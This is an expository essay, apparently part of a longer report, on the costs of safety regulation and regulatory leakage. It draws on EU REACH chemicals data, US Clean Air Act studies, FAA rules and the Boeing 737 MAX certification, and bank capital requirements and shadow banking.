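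Registration is also only a small part of the cost of chemicals legislation. Spread over 11 years, €3 billion is less than €0.3 billion a year. Based on Maroulis and colleagues' figures, all the laws in their chemicals group cost about €2.8 billion a year, roughly ten times as much. So although ChemSec's 0.048% is a fair check on the registration forecasts, it is a poor guide to the total cost of keeping chemicals safe.

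Compliance spending leaves out some of the costs. Nearly half of the companies surveyed for the Commission had moved research staff or money to compliance work, and about a third said that REACH had delayed new products. About a quarter of firms in the telephone survey reported doing more research, but many saw the extra work as a search for replacements that brought no commercial advantage.

Two-thirds of firms nevertheless saw no effect on their international competitiveness, and 80–85% reported no change in imports or exports. Most manufacturers and importers that did notice an effect called it negative. These are opinions, and the survey couldn't include firms that had already closed. But they fit how REACH works, since foreign companies that want to sell a chemical in the EU must also make sure someone registers it.

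However, a product rule imposes the same costs on domestic and foreign manufacturers only if it also covers imported goods made with the regulated substance. A manufacturer in the EU may need special authorisation to use an especially dangerous substance, such as one that causes cancer. A manufacturer elsewhere can use the same substance without authorisation and export the finished product to the EU. The Commission admitted in its ten-year review that this put European manufacturers at a disadvantage.

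### The bill for small firms

The one-off cost of registering a substance under REACH depends partly on tonnage, but it does not fall in proportion to sales, so a firm that sells less of the substance pays more per tonne. According to the European Commission, the 2013 registrations cost about €459 million for 2,998 substances, or around €153,000 per substance.

Companies that make the same substance share the test results. A firm that did not pay for the tests buys a "letter of access", which entitles it to rely on the results. Sharing should help small firms, but they complained about the price of the letters, and a case study for the Commission found that some of the cost-sharing conditions set in 2010 were unfair and discriminatory. Small firms also relied more on outside consultants. Applying for authorisation to use an especially dangerous substance cost about €230,000, though the cost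 was falling as companies gained experience.

The Commission had tried to protect small producers by reducing the tests required for the smallest quantities. For substances made in amounts of 1–10 tonnes, the projected cost of registration in the 2015 study was €228 million in total, less than the original forecast of €295 million. For 10–100 tonnes, it was as much as €1.14 billion, nearly double the forecast of €581 million. The reduced testing seems to have kept costs down for the smallest quantities, but producers just above the 10-tonne threshold faced much of the overrun.

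The study concluded that REACH burdened small and medium-sized companies more than large ones, and reported fears that it would drive some out of the market and discourage newcomers. Maroulis and colleagues found the same pattern across EU regulation. A rule that applies to all firms can thus impose a disproportionate cost on small ones, as in clinical trials, where the smallest drug developers pay the most per patient.

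### A tougher test from American factories

All these figures depend on what companies report spending. A regulation can also make a factory less efficient, for example by forcing it to use a slower process, without anyone recording the loss as a compliance cost. Greenstone, List and Syverson (2012) looked for such losses in factories' output in *The Effects of Environmental Regulation on the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing*.

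They relied on the fact that rules under the Clean Air Act differ by county. Each year, the US Environmental Protection Agency labels every county according to whether its air meets national standards for certain pollutants. A plant that emits a pollutant faces much stricter rules if its county fails the standard for that pollutant. If the plant builds or expands, it must achieve the lowest possible emissions regardless of cost, whereas regulators take cost into account in counties that pass. Two similar factories could therefore face very different rules at the same time.

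Greenstone and colleagues used nearly 1.2 million annual records of manufacturing plants from 1972 to 1993. They compared polluting plants' total factor productivity in years when their county failed the standard with their productivity in years when it passed. They also compared polluting plants with cleaner plants in the same counties, so that a local recession, for example, would not look like an effect of the rules. Among plants that survived, productivity fell by 2.6%.

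That figure is probably too low, for two reasons that the researchers could correct for. First, the plants hurt most may have closed and dropped out of the data. Stricter rules raised the share of polluting plants that closed each year by about 0.4 percentage points, from an average of 3.7%. Allowing for the missing plants increases the estimated fall in productivity to about 3.3%.

The second reason is that the data record a plant's revenue, not how much it produces. If a factory makes less but charges more, its revenue can hide the loss. Greenstone and colleagues checked this with ready-mixed concrete, for which they had both prices and quantities. When productivity was measured by revenue, concrete plants under stricter rules appeared to lose only 0.6%. But their prices had risen by 2.7%, and the amount they made from the same inputs had fallen by 3.3%, though the last figure could be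 due to chance. Concrete is expensive to transport, so plants compete mainly with others nearby, which often face the same county's rules. This makes it easier for a plant to raise its price.

Across manufacturing, prices rise by about 0.35% for every 1% fall in productivity. After also correcting for this, Greenstone and colleagues put the total fall in productivity at 4.8%. (Applying the price correction to the full 3.3% would give about 5.1%, so they seem to have applied it only to the original 2.6%.) The loss comes to about $21 billion a year in 2010 dollars, or 8.8% of manufacturing profits.

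Greenstone and colleagues calculated the 8.8% by comparing the value of lost output with total profits. They did not observe profits falling by that much. The value of lost output would equal lost profits only if manufacturers couldn't raise their prices. The researchers' own correction shows that manufacturers did raise prices, so customers must have borne part of the cost.

The loss was also concentrated in one industry. Makers of organic chemicals (carbon-based chemicals such as solvents) lost about 17% of their productivity, or $9.2 billion of output a year. That is more than four-fifths of the $11 billion loss for all polluting industries together, before the two corrections. Producers of metals other than iron lost 6.3%, and makers of rubber and plastic goods lost 2.4%. Pulp and paper mills became 2.5% more productive under the stricter rules, and the remaining industries showed no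 clear effect.

A 17% loss is far larger than one would expect from the EU's cost figures. One likely explanation is that American regulators in this period often required plants to install specific equipment, when a cheaper method might have cut emissions just as well. Another is that the EU figures cover only direct spending. Something else may also have been hurting chemical plants in the counties with dirty air. The overall estimate is more dependable, though it too varies with the method, from 1.6% to 4.4% before the corrections.

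### Jobs lost and jobs moved

*The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity* (Greenstone, 2001), an earlier study of the same law, estimates that counties that failed the air standards lost about 590,000 jobs, $37 billion of capital and $75 billion of output in polluting industries between 1972 and 1987, relative to counties that passed. The job losses equal 3.4% of all manufacturing employment, but the true number could be anywhere from about 118,000 to 1.07 million jobs.

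The United States did not necessarily lose 590,000 jobs. When a company moves a job from a regulated county to a less regulated one, the comparison counts it twice, as a loss in the first county and a gain in the second. If all of the measured effect came from such moves, the regulated counties would have lost about 295,000 jobs and the country as a whole none.

Greenstone doubts that relocation explains the whole effect. Counties often went in and out of compliance, so a company couldn't be sure of escaping the rules by moving. Steel and paper mills are also too expensive to abandon lightly, and the rules slowed growth even at plants that stayed open throughout. But the data can't show how much production went to other American counties and how much went abroad or disappeared.

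It makes little difference to a regulated county where its lost jobs went. This leakage within a single country shows that business can move when rules differ between places, even if the national economy suffers much less. Greenstone and colleagues cite research by Reed Walker, who found that workers in newly regulated plants lost about $9 billion in earnings over eight years after Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990.

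### How large are the effects overall?

These American studies are part of a much larger literature. *The impacts of environmental regulations on competitiveness* (Dechezlepretre and Sato, 2017) reviews research on trade, employment, factory location, productivity and innovation. It concludes that environmental rules can measurably harm competitiveness in the short run, but that the effects are small compared with general trends in production.

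The main exceptions are industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy, where the harm to firms is concentrated. Greenstone and colleagues' result for organic chemicals is an extreme example. An average for all manufacturing may therefore be reassuring about the economy but a poor guide to the effects on the firms a rule mainly targets.

Abiri argues that well-designed environmental standards can pay for themselves by prompting innovation, and the economist Michael Porter made a similar case in 1991. Dechezlepretre and Sato's review found good evidence that environmental rules lead companies to develop cleaner technology, but the gains did not seem large enough to cover the regulated companies' costs. The higher productivity at American paper mills shows that an industry can benefit overall, but on the evidence so far, stricter rules will probably cost a firm something.

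Whether the rules were worth having depends on their benefits as well as their costs. The Commission estimated that REACH could bring health and environmental benefits of €100 billion over 25–30 years. Companies receive little of that benefit, so they have reason to resist a rule even when society gains from it.

### The EU looks for savings

Worries about competitiveness have led the EU to loosen some of its chemicals rules. In June 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to simplify laws on hazard labels, cosmetics and fertilisers, according to EUbusiness' *EU reaches deal to simplify rules for the chemicals sector* (2026). Among other things, the deal removes compulsory font sizes for labels on chemicals sent between businesses and speeds up procedures for new kinds of fertiliser. Parliament and the member states still had to approve the deal formally,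 and they hoped to bring it into force by the end of the year.

*Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?* (Lorusso, September 2026) raised doubts about the future of a proposal for stricter rules, which would add a safety margin for people's exposure to several chemicals at once.

The Commission also launched a Critical Chemicals Alliance in January 2026. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and the European Environmental Bureau, object that it will steer public money and policy towards business as usual, as reported in WebWire's *How industry influence is shaping the EU's chemicals future*.

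Supporters of the June deal say it will reduce companies' costs and make the industry more competitive. The older cost assessment suggests that simpler paperwork can't save very much. Maroulis and colleagues found that administrative work, such as preparing registrations, permits and labels, made up only 10% of the cost of regulation. Equipment and running costs made up about 71%, and taxes and fees most of the rest. Even if the EU had abolished all of this administrative work, chemical companies would have saved about 0.2% of their turnover. Soap and detergent makers would have gained more, since paperwork was 28% of their regulatory costs. To save the whole industry much more, the EU would have to relax the rules that make companies filter emissions, protect workers or test products.

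## What does safety cost in aviation, and what did the race between Boeing and Airbus show?

The safety rules of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) apply to every airline that flies between American cities, so rivals on these routes mostly bear the same costs. They can't avoid the rules by moving elsewhere, as a chemical company sometimes can by moving production. Boeing and Airbus are in a similar position, because both need approval from American and European regulators to sell in both markets. Yet Boeing's 737 MAX, built to compete with the Airbus A320neo, won FAA approval with a flaw that contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

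### What airline rules cost

The FAA tightened the limits on pilots' working hours in *Flightcrew Member Duty and Rest Requirements* (2012). It expected the rule to cost the industry $297 million and bring benefits of $247–470 million, according to AviationPros' *FAA Issues Final Rule on Pilot Fatigue*. The cost averages about $30 million a year for all American passenger airlines combined over the ten years the estimate covers.

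Compart (2012), in *What's Behind The Crew Rest Rule's Lower Price Tag?*, reported that the FAA first estimated the ten-year cost of its 2010 proposal at $1.3 billion, while airlines estimated nearly $20 billion. The final estimate was lower partly because the FAA exempted cargo airlines. AVweb's *FAA Affirms Cargo Airlines Exempt From Safety Rule* reports that a later FAA analysis found including cargo airlines would have cost $452 million and brought only $10 million in benefits. The exemption therefore explains less than half of the drop from $1.3 billion, though the two totals may not discount future spending in the same way.

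All of these figures are forecasts. Airlines had a reason to overestimate costs, as chemical companies did before REACH, and the FAA had a reason to show that its rule was worth the money. The FAA also invited cargo airlines to follow the rule voluntarily. An airline that accepted would have taken on a cost that its rivals could avoid by keeping their crews flying for longer.

A 2013 rule on pilot training, which followed a fatal crash in 2009, had costs on a similar scale. The FAA estimated them at $354 million and the benefits at $689 million, according to AVweb's *FAA Issues Final Pilot Training Rule*.

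The cost of experience requirements is harder to estimate. The FAA's *Pilot Certification and Qualification Requirements for Air Carrier Operations* (2013) generally requires co-pilots to have 1,500 hours of flying time, though some can qualify with fewer. Trainees bear much of the cost because they must build up those hours before an airline can hire them. Airlines pay indirectly if a shortage of qualified pilots pushes up wages.

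### What airport security did to passenger numbers

Some safety measures cost an industry far more in lost customers than in compliance spending. Air travel fell after the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001. *The Impact of the 9/11 Terrorist Attacks* (2006), a briefing by the airlines' trade association, IATA, reviews studies that found part of the fall was permanent and attributed the loss to the attacks and the security measures together.

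Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2007), in *The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures*, separated the effect of baggage screening from that of fear of terrorism. American airports began screening checked baggage at different times, while that fear affected all of them. By comparing airports before and after screening began, the researchers estimated that it cut passenger numbers by about 6% overall and 9% at the fifty busiest airports. They also found that the government's takeover of passenger screening had little effect. The estimates could be wrong if the airports that started early were losing passengers for some other reason.

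Baggage screening gave no airline an advantage over another at the same airport, since all their passengers faced the same delays, but the whole market shrank. If air travel had an elasticity of 1, as in the earlier price example, it would take a 6% rise in fares to cause a 6% loss of passengers. Some of the missing passengers presumably drove instead, which is much more dangerous. In that sense, the rule caused leakage from a closely regulated form of transport to a less regulated one.

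### How much of an aircraft's cost is certification?

Before a new airliner can carry passengers, the FAA has to certify that its design meets safety standards. This takes years. Boeing applied for approval of the 737 MAX in January 2012 and received it in March 2017, although it was designing and testing the aircraft for most of that time.

The cost of safety in aviation is hard to isolate. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the final report of an 18-month investigation by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, cites two estimates that the industry analyst Richard Aboulafia made in 2011. He put the cost of developing a new airliner at about $10 billion, and of fitting new engines to the existing 737 at about $3 billion. Neither estimate separates certification from the engineering and testing that Boeing would have needed anyway. As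 with clinical trials, it is hard to know how much of the development work a company would do without a regulator.

There is better evidence that Boeing stood to save little by trimming its tests. In 2012 it cut 2,000 hours from its avionics testing for the MAX and considered cutting 3,000 hours of flight-test support and 8,000 hours in an engineering simulator. Even at an assumed $1,000 an hour, all 13,000 hours would have cost $13 million, less than half a percent of a $3 billion programme.

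### Boeing's answer to the A320neo

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, an existing airliner with new engines that promised up to 15% better fuel efficiency. Boeing was planning an entirely new aircraft for the end of the decade, and in January 2011 the head of its airliner business told employees that customers saw little sense in putting new engines on an old design.

That spring, American Airlines reportedly warned Boeing that it was about to order hundreds of planes from Airbus. American had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade. In July it announced an order for 260 Airbus aircraft, half of them A320neos, and committed to 200 from Boeing, half of them 737s with new engines. Boeing formally launched the 737 MAX in August, with commitments from five airlines for 496 aircraft.

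Updating the 737 was quicker and cheaper than designing a new aircraft, and it made certification easier. The FAA approved the MAX by amending the certificate of an aircraft it had first approved in 1967. It allowed Boeing to leave out a system, common in newly certified aircraft since 1982, that helps pilots prioritize when several warnings appear at once. Boeing had argued that adding the system would be impractical and too expensive. Makers of Class II medical devices benefit from a similar arrangement when they show that a product resembles one already on sale. If regulators require less of updates than of new designs, companies under time pressure have a reason to keep updating old designs.

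The MAX's engines were larger than the old ones and sat in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in certain conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS to compensate, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The software relied on only one of the two sensors that measure the angle at which the aircraft meets the oncoming air.

### The value of avoiding a simulator

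Boeing told airlines in its marketing that pilots who already flew the previous 737 could move to the MAX without simulator training. In a December 2011 contract, it agreed to give Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. Southwest eventually had 200 MAXs on firm order and options on another 191, so the discount could have cost Boeing $200–391 million. The credit-rating agency Moody's estimated that Boeing made $12–15 million on each MAX, so the discount would have taken about 7–8% of that.

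The FAA ultimately approved a computer course that took about two hours. Two years before the FAA made its provisional decision, Boeing had announced that pilots would not need simulator training.

This goal affected the design of the aircraft. In 2013 managers rejected an additional airspeed indicator because of its cost and because it might lead to simulator training. The same year, employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. They wrote in their minutes that calling it new might have "a greater certification and training impact". In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and called the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA about the test,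 though the rules did not require Boeing to do so.

In March 2016 Boeing made MCAS more powerful at low speeds. Hours later, it asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know that MCAS had become more powerful, and congressional investigators could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer who approved the more powerful version, later said he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

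### Boeing employees working for the regulator

The FAA lets some of a manufacturer's employees check designs on its behalf. This means the agency needs fewer staff and can draw on engineers who know the aircraft well, but those engineers answer to both the FAA and their employer.

Nine days after the second crash, the US transportation secretary ordered an audit of how the FAA had certified the MAX (FAA, *737 MAX Timeline*, 2020). The auditors found that by 2016 the FAA had delegated 87% of the certification work to Boeing, including plans that covered MCAS (Fierce Electronics, *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*). They also concluded that Boeing's procedures did not give the employees doing this work enough independence (AIN, 2021).

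Boeing surveyed these employees in 2016. Of those who replied, 39% felt undue pressure and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. At least four knew about the ten-second test, and the congressional investigators found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In June 2016 one of them warned colleagues about what MCAS might do if a sensor failed, but they dismissed the concern and the FAA never heard about it.

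### Two crashes and a grounding

On October 29, 2018, a 737 MAX operated by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A mechanic had just fitted a second-hand sensor whose readings were wrong by 21 degrees. MCAS used these readings and pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots fought to keep control. The same thing had happened on the previous flight, but an off-duty pilot in the cockpit realised that the crew could cut the power to the motor MCAS was using.

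A repair company had miscalibrated the sensor, and Lion Air's mechanic had not caught the error. The MAX was supposed to warn pilots when its two sensors gave different readings, but more than 80% of the aircraft had no working warning. Boeing had discovered this in August 2017 and planned to fix it in 2020.

Airlines kept flying the MAX after the crash. In February 2019, a draft FAA review concluded that Boeing had complied with the rules during the MAX's certification. On March 10, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. A faulty sensor reading had again triggered MCAS. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the aircraft before the FAA did on March 13.

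### The saving and the bill

By January 2020, Boeing put the cost of the crashes and the grounding at nearly $19 billion.

| Cost | Amount |
|---|---|
| Southwest's discount if the FAA required simulator training | $200–391 million |
| The same discount on all 3,600 MAXs on order at certification (hypothetical) | $3.6 billion |
| Extra cost of a new design over new engines | about $7 billion |
| Cost of the crashes and grounding up to January 2020 | nearly $19 billion |

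The bill was at least 48 times the discount to Southwest and more than five times what Boeing would have lost by giving every customer the same discount. It kept growing after January 2020, when Boeing recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots after all.

The comparison is a little unfair to Boeing, because the company knew the possible saving in advance but could only guess at the chance of a disaster. If it had weighed the Southwest discount against a $19 billion loss, skipping the training would have made financial sense if the chance of disaster from doing so was below about 1–2%. Boeing's managers probably thought the chance was far lower, and Teal's account suggests that some of them didn't know enough to judge, so the prospect of a huge loss probably did little to deter them.

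It is also unclear whether simulator training alone would have prevented the crashes. Boeing later decided to connect MCAS to both sensors and to stop it from activating repeatedly. Making those changes during development would probably have cost much less than any amount in the table.

### Was competition to blame?

Competition clearly affected the MAX. Boeing changed its plans within months of the threat from American Airlines, and senior managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room to remind staff of the schedule. The Democratic majority's staff wrote the congressional report, sometimes in harsh language, but much of this evidence comes from Boeing's own records and interviews with its managers.

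However, the FAA's oversight was already weak before the race with the A320neo. Boeing had designed another aircraft, the 787 Dreamliner, before Airbus launched the A320neo. Regulators grounded the 787 in January 2013 after two battery incidents, and American accident investigators found that FAA oversight had been inadequate and that the Boeing employees who acted for the agency had missed serious problems.

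Boeing could also have afforded to take more care. Between 2013 and 2019 it spent $17.4 billion on dividends and $43.1 billion on share buybacks, about 20 times the estimated cost of developing the MAX. Several current and former employees told the investigators that Boeing had begun to put finance ahead of engineering after its 1997 merger with McDonnell Douglas. Airbus competed in the same market without a comparable failure. The race seems to have made existing weaknesses at Boeing and the FAA more dangerous.

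One disaster is also a poor guide to aviation in general. The Department of Transportation OIG, which carried out the audit, acknowledged that the FAA had historically had an excellent safety record. *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (Gupta, 2020) summarises a report by Will Hunt at Berkeley that uses aviation as a case study in adopting AI safety standards. It describes a measured approach that begins with applications that are not safety-critical. MCAS was not AI in the modern sense, but Boeing departed from this kind of caution when it gave automated software control over the aircraft's nose without classifying the software as safety-critical.

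### Who punished Boeing?

The market punished Boeing largely because regulators had stopped the MAX from flying. Investors did not punish it for the first crash, and its shares rose from $383 three weeks before the Lion Air accident to $440 four months after it. They had fallen to $355 by December 2019, nearly nine months after the grounding, though other news may have moved the price too. Most of the $19 billion bill also seems to have followed from the grounding, because Boeing could not deliver the aircraft and airlines wanted compensation for planes they couldn't use. Southwest was reportedly losing $67,000 a day on each of its 34 MAXs, or about $2.3 million a day in total.

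Boeing's share of the two companies' deliveries then fell from 50% in 2018 to 31% in 2019. It delivered 806 airliners in 2018 to Airbus's 800, and 380 in 2019 to Airbus's 863.

By the end of October 2026, Boeing had regained much of that share, with about 46% of the two companies' deliveries that year. Orient Aviation's *Boeing records strongest order numbers for October in 30 years* (2026) reports that Boeing had delivered 524 aircraft, up from 493 a year earlier. (The article calls this a nine-month total, but it appears to include October.) Reuters' *Airbus, Boeing need busy December to hit 2026 jet delivery targets* (2026) reports that Airbus needed 160 deliveries in December to reach its target of 870. Airbus had delivered 87 aircraft in November, according to CAPA's *Airbus reports 23 commercial aircraft orders and 87 deliveries for Nov-2026* (2026), which implies 623 by the end of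 October.

Airlines and leasing companies are still ordering the MAX. Boeing received 300 orders in the third quarter of 2026, according to CAPA's *Boeing books 300 commercial aircraft orders in 3Q2026* (2026). In October it received another 165, including 150 for the MAX, and had no cancellations. Airbus received 23 orders in November, but orders vary so much from month to month that this is weak evidence of which company is ahead.

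We can't tell from the 2026 share how much lasting damage the crashes did, because deliveries reflect orders from years before, and Boeing has since been through a pandemic and a 2024 accident in which a panel blew off a MAX in flight. Airlines also had little choice, since any that wanted to leave Boeing would have had to join the queue at Airbus, which needs a record December to meet its own target. With more manufacturers to choose from, airlines could have taken more of their business away from Boeing, but Boeing would also have had more rivals to race against before the crashes.

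## What do bank safety rules cost, and does business move to less regulated rivals?

Airlines unhappy with Boeing had only one other large manufacturer to turn to, but a company that wants a loan can usually choose among many banks and non-bank lenders. It cares mainly about the interest rate and can leave quickly if safety rules raise its lender's costs. One would therefore expect competition to erode safety in banking, and economists have measured how much business actually moves.

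The main safety rule for banks is the capital requirement, the minimum share of a bank's assets that must be funded by its owners' money rather than debt. A bank can lend out its capital like any other money, but the rule limits how much of its lending it can fund by borrowing, which includes taking deposits. BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. banks to make final push on capital rule changes* (2026) describes capital as funds that banks "must set aside", a common but misleading phrase.

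Suppose a bank has lent 100, of which 10 came from shareholders and 90 from depositors and other creditors. If borrowers fail to repay 8, the shareholders lose most of their money, but the bank can still pay everyone else. If shareholders had put in only 5, the same losses would have left the bank unable to repay its debts in full.

Regulators usually measure capital against risk-weighted assets, a total in which safer assets count for less. Under the American rules before the 2008 financial crisis, a business loan counted at full value, a home mortgage counted at half, and cash didn't count at all. A bank with $100 of business loans and $100 of mortgages therefore had $150 of risk-weighted assets, and a 10% requirement would have obliged it to have $15 of capital.

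### From a point of capital to the price of a loan

Bankers argue that a bank with more capital has to charge more for its loans, because shareholders expect a higher return than depositors do. Shareholders expect more because they bear losses first. When a bank has more capital, the same losses are spread over more shareholders' money, so each share is less risky and investors should accept a lower return on it. Under the theory that the economists Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller published in 1958, this lower return fully offsets the expense of using more shareholders' money if there are no taxes, subsidies or bankruptcy costs, so extra capital adds nothing to the bank's funding costs.

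A single loan shows the gap between the two views. Suppose a bank funds a business loan of 100 with 10 of capital and 90 of debt. Its shareholders expect a 12% return after tax, its creditors expect 4%, and the government taxes profits at 25%. The bank needs to earn 1.60 before tax to give shareholders their 1.20, plus 3.60 to pay its creditors. Ignoring staff costs and bad loans, it must charge 5.20% on the loan.

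Now the regulator raises the requirement from 10% to 11%. If shareholders still insist on 12%, the bank needs 1.76% of the loan before tax for them and 3.56% for creditors, so it must charge 5.32%. The loan rate rises by 0.12 percentage points, or 12 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). A company that borrows $1 million pays $1,200 more a year.

If Modigliani and Miller are right, investors as a group still want 4.80, because the loan itself is no riskier than before. Creditors get 3.56, which leaves 1.24 for shareholders, a return of 11.3%. The only extra cost is tax, because a bank can deduct interest from its taxable profit but not the return to shareholders. The bank then has to charge about 5.213%, which is 1.3 basis points more, or $133 a year on the same loan.

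The true cost probably lies between these figures. Because governments insure deposits and creditors of large banks may expect a bailout, a bank with little capital doesn't pay much more to borrow than a safer one. This government backing subsidises debt, so a bank that replaces debt with capital loses some of the subsidy. That loss is a cost to the bank, but taxpayers carry less of the risk.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, estimated in 2010 that each extra percentage point of capital would raise loan rates by 13 basis points. It assumed that shareholders would demand the same return as before and that banks would pass the whole cost on to borrowers. The estimate is similar to the first calculation because both make the same assumption, so we can't use it to check whether that assumption is right.

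The size of the increase matters for a bank that bears the cost alone. An increase of 12 basis points is 2.3% of the loan's original price. At the elasticity of 4 used in the earlier price example, the bank would lose about 9% of its lending. It would lose about 1% if the increase were 1.3 basis points.

### What banks paid to avoid the rule

Banks have an interest in saying that capital is expensive, so Kisin and Manela (2016), in *The Shadow Cost of Bank Capital Requirements*, estimated its cost from what banks paid to get around the requirements.

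Before the crisis, some large banks sponsored separate entities called conduits, which held loans and other assets and funded them with short-term debt called asset-backed commercial paper. The bank guaranteed that debt, so it still bore the risk of the assets. But the capital rules counted none of the guarantee before 2004, and only 10% of it after that. The bank could therefore report a higher capital ratio without raising capital, if it paid the slightly higher interest rate on the conduit's debt.

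Suppose a bank has 1,000 of assets, all counted in full, and 90 of capital, a ratio of 9%. It moves 100 of the assets into a conduit. Ignoring the 10% of the moved assets that still counts, its reported ratio rises to 10% (90 divided by 900). If conduit debt costs an extra 0.03% after tax, this costs the bank 0.03 a year. If raising the ratio by another point were worth more than that to the bank, it would have moved more assets. So as long as the bank uses the loophole and could still use it more, the extra cost of the last assets it moved shows what the requirement costs it.

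Kisin and Manela applied this reasoning to 18 American banking groups between 2002 and 2007. These 18, out of more than 2,500 in the country, held about half of all bank assets and operated much closer to the regulatory minimum than the others. A one-point rise in the requirement would have cost the 18 together about $220 million a year. The average bank's cost would have been $14 million, and Manela (2016), summarising the study, puts the cost at roughly 0.4% of annual profits. Estimates for individual banks in Kisin and Manela's 2015 draft range from $0.4 million at First National Bank of Omaha to $51 million at Citibank.

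The cost is about 0.3 basis points after tax when spread over all of the banks' assets. Even if loans made up only half of those assets and banks recovered the whole cost from borrowers, loan rates would have to rise by less than a tenth of the Basel Committee's figure of 13 basis points.

The cost of conduits is somewhat uncertain, so the researchers also calculated an upper bound using a deliberately inflated cost of capital. The 2015 draft put this bound at about $1 billion a year for all the banks combined. Manela's later summary gives $140 million for the average bank, which is ten times the main estimate and would be fairly close to the official figure. The main estimate is more plausible than the bound, but too imprecise to settle the argument.

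The requirement cost these banks little partly because they could avoid it cheaply, so the low cost of compliance isn't evidence that capital is cheap. Manela calculates that regulators would have had to raise the requirement by ten percentage points to get banks to hold one more percentage point of real capital. If regulators had closed the loophole, each point would have made the banks safer but would probably have cost them more. The study also covers a boom, when investors accepted very little extra interest for holding conduit debt.

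### When a foreign bank is next door

A bank can move assets into a conduit without losing the business. Leakage to less regulated rivals is a greater threat because the bank loses the customer.

Britain offers an unusually good test. Its regulators set a separate minimum capital ratio for each British bank and each British subsidiary of a foreign bank, and changed these ratios over time, whereas most countries applied the same minimum to every bank. A foreign bank could also lend in Britain through a branch, which is legally part of the parent company and follows its home country's capital rules. A branch and a subsidiary could therefore compete for the same borrower under different rules.

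*Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?* (Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek, 2014) found that banks lent less after regulators raised their requirements. It also matched foreign branches with relevant groups of regulated competitors, and found that the branches lent more when regulators tightened requirements for those competitors. This increase offset about one-third of the initial cut. If regulated banks reduced their lending by £300 million, the branches would add about £100 million.

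Regulators may have raised requirements for banks that were already in trouble and would have cut their lending anyway. That could exaggerate the rule's effect on regulated banks. Branches may also have picked up customers from weak banks regardless of the rule. But a general fall in demand for loans can't explain the results, since it would have reduced lending by the branches too.

Counting only these branches, leakage offset one-third of the cut in lending and left two-thirds in place. The rule still restrained lending, but the regulated banks lost business to competitors in the same city.

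### Mortgages outside the banks

Leakage has been larger in American mortgage lending. Shadow banks are lenders that don't take deposits, so bank capital rules don't apply to them. They typically make mortgages and quickly sell them on. Shadow banks' share of new home loans nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015 (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2018, *Fintech, regulatory arbitrage, and the rise of shadow banks*).

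To find out how much of this growth came from regulation, Buchak and colleagues used difference-in-differences on four increases in the burden on banks. Regulators raised capital requirements and changed the treatment of mortgage servicing rights, which are rights to collect payments on a loan for a fee. Banks also faced lawsuits over their earlier mortgages. Finally, the government closed the Office of Thrift Supervision and moved the lenders it had supervised to another regulator. Each change affected some places more than others, depending on which banks lent there. They found that banks cut back lending most where their burden grew most, and that shadow banks replaced part of that lending.

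These comparisons alone don't show how much of the national trend regulation caused, so the researchers built a model of the mortgage market. In it, regulation accounts for about 60% of shadow banks' growth and technology for 30%. An earlier draft, reported in Chicago Booth's *What's Driving the Growth in 'Shadow Banking'*, gave up to 55% and 35%. The split depends on the details of the model, but regulation's share was larger in both versions.

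The 60% includes the effects of lawsuits and changes in supervision, so it overstates the effect of capital requirements alone. Lower prices also don't fully explain why shadow banks gained business. The online lenders among them charged 14–16 basis points more than other lenders and seemed to offer a better service. At least some borrowers were therefore willing to pay more for a convenient loan than the 12 basis points that a point of capital costs in the pessimistic calculation above.

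Shadow banks also depended on government support. The online lenders relied almost entirely on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy and guarantee a large share of American mortgages. Without such buyers, a lender with no deposits would have struggled to grow so fast. In a later model, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues let banks choose between keeping and selling loans, and found that disruptions in the market for sold loans affected lending much more than changes in capital requirements did.

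Kress (2026), in *Courting Crisis*, a critique of recent American proposals to cut capital requirements, points out that banks' share of all credit to households and businesses has been broadly stable since 2000. It rose between 2011 and 2016, while regulators were raising requirements. This is consistent with the mortgage study, because banks can lose share in one market and gain it in others, but it suggests that the mortgage market is a poor guide to lending as a whole. However, many lenders that compete with banks did badly in the years after 2008, so the banks' share might have risen further under lighter rules.

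Kress adds that some leakage of business to less regulated lenders may be harmless or even useful, if risk moves from heavily indebted banks to lenders with more capital of their own. Otherwise, Kress argues, regulators should extend the rules to the new lenders instead of relaxing them for the banks. Both groups would then bear the cost of the rules, though regulators may lack the legal power to extend them.

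### Fear of Japanese banks and the first Basel accord

Houston, Lin and Ma (2012), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows*, studied lending and other bank flows from 26 countries to 120 between 1996 and 2007. They found that banks sent more money to countries with lighter regulation. The link was much stronger when the receiving country was a developed one that protected property and creditors well. A rich country therefore has more to fear from weak rules in another rich country, where banks already trust the courts, than from those in a remote tax haven. Because the study compares countries that differ in many ways, it is weaker evidence of cause and effect than the British study.

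Governments tried to solve this problem long before anyone measured it. In 1983, after Latin American borrowers stopped repaying American banks, Congress told regulators to make banks hold more capital and to press other countries to do the same. American bankers objected that stricter rules at home would move business to foreign rivals, especially Japanese banks, which had become some of the largest in the world while holding much less capital for their size. By the late 1980s, Japanese banks had more than a third of international lending.

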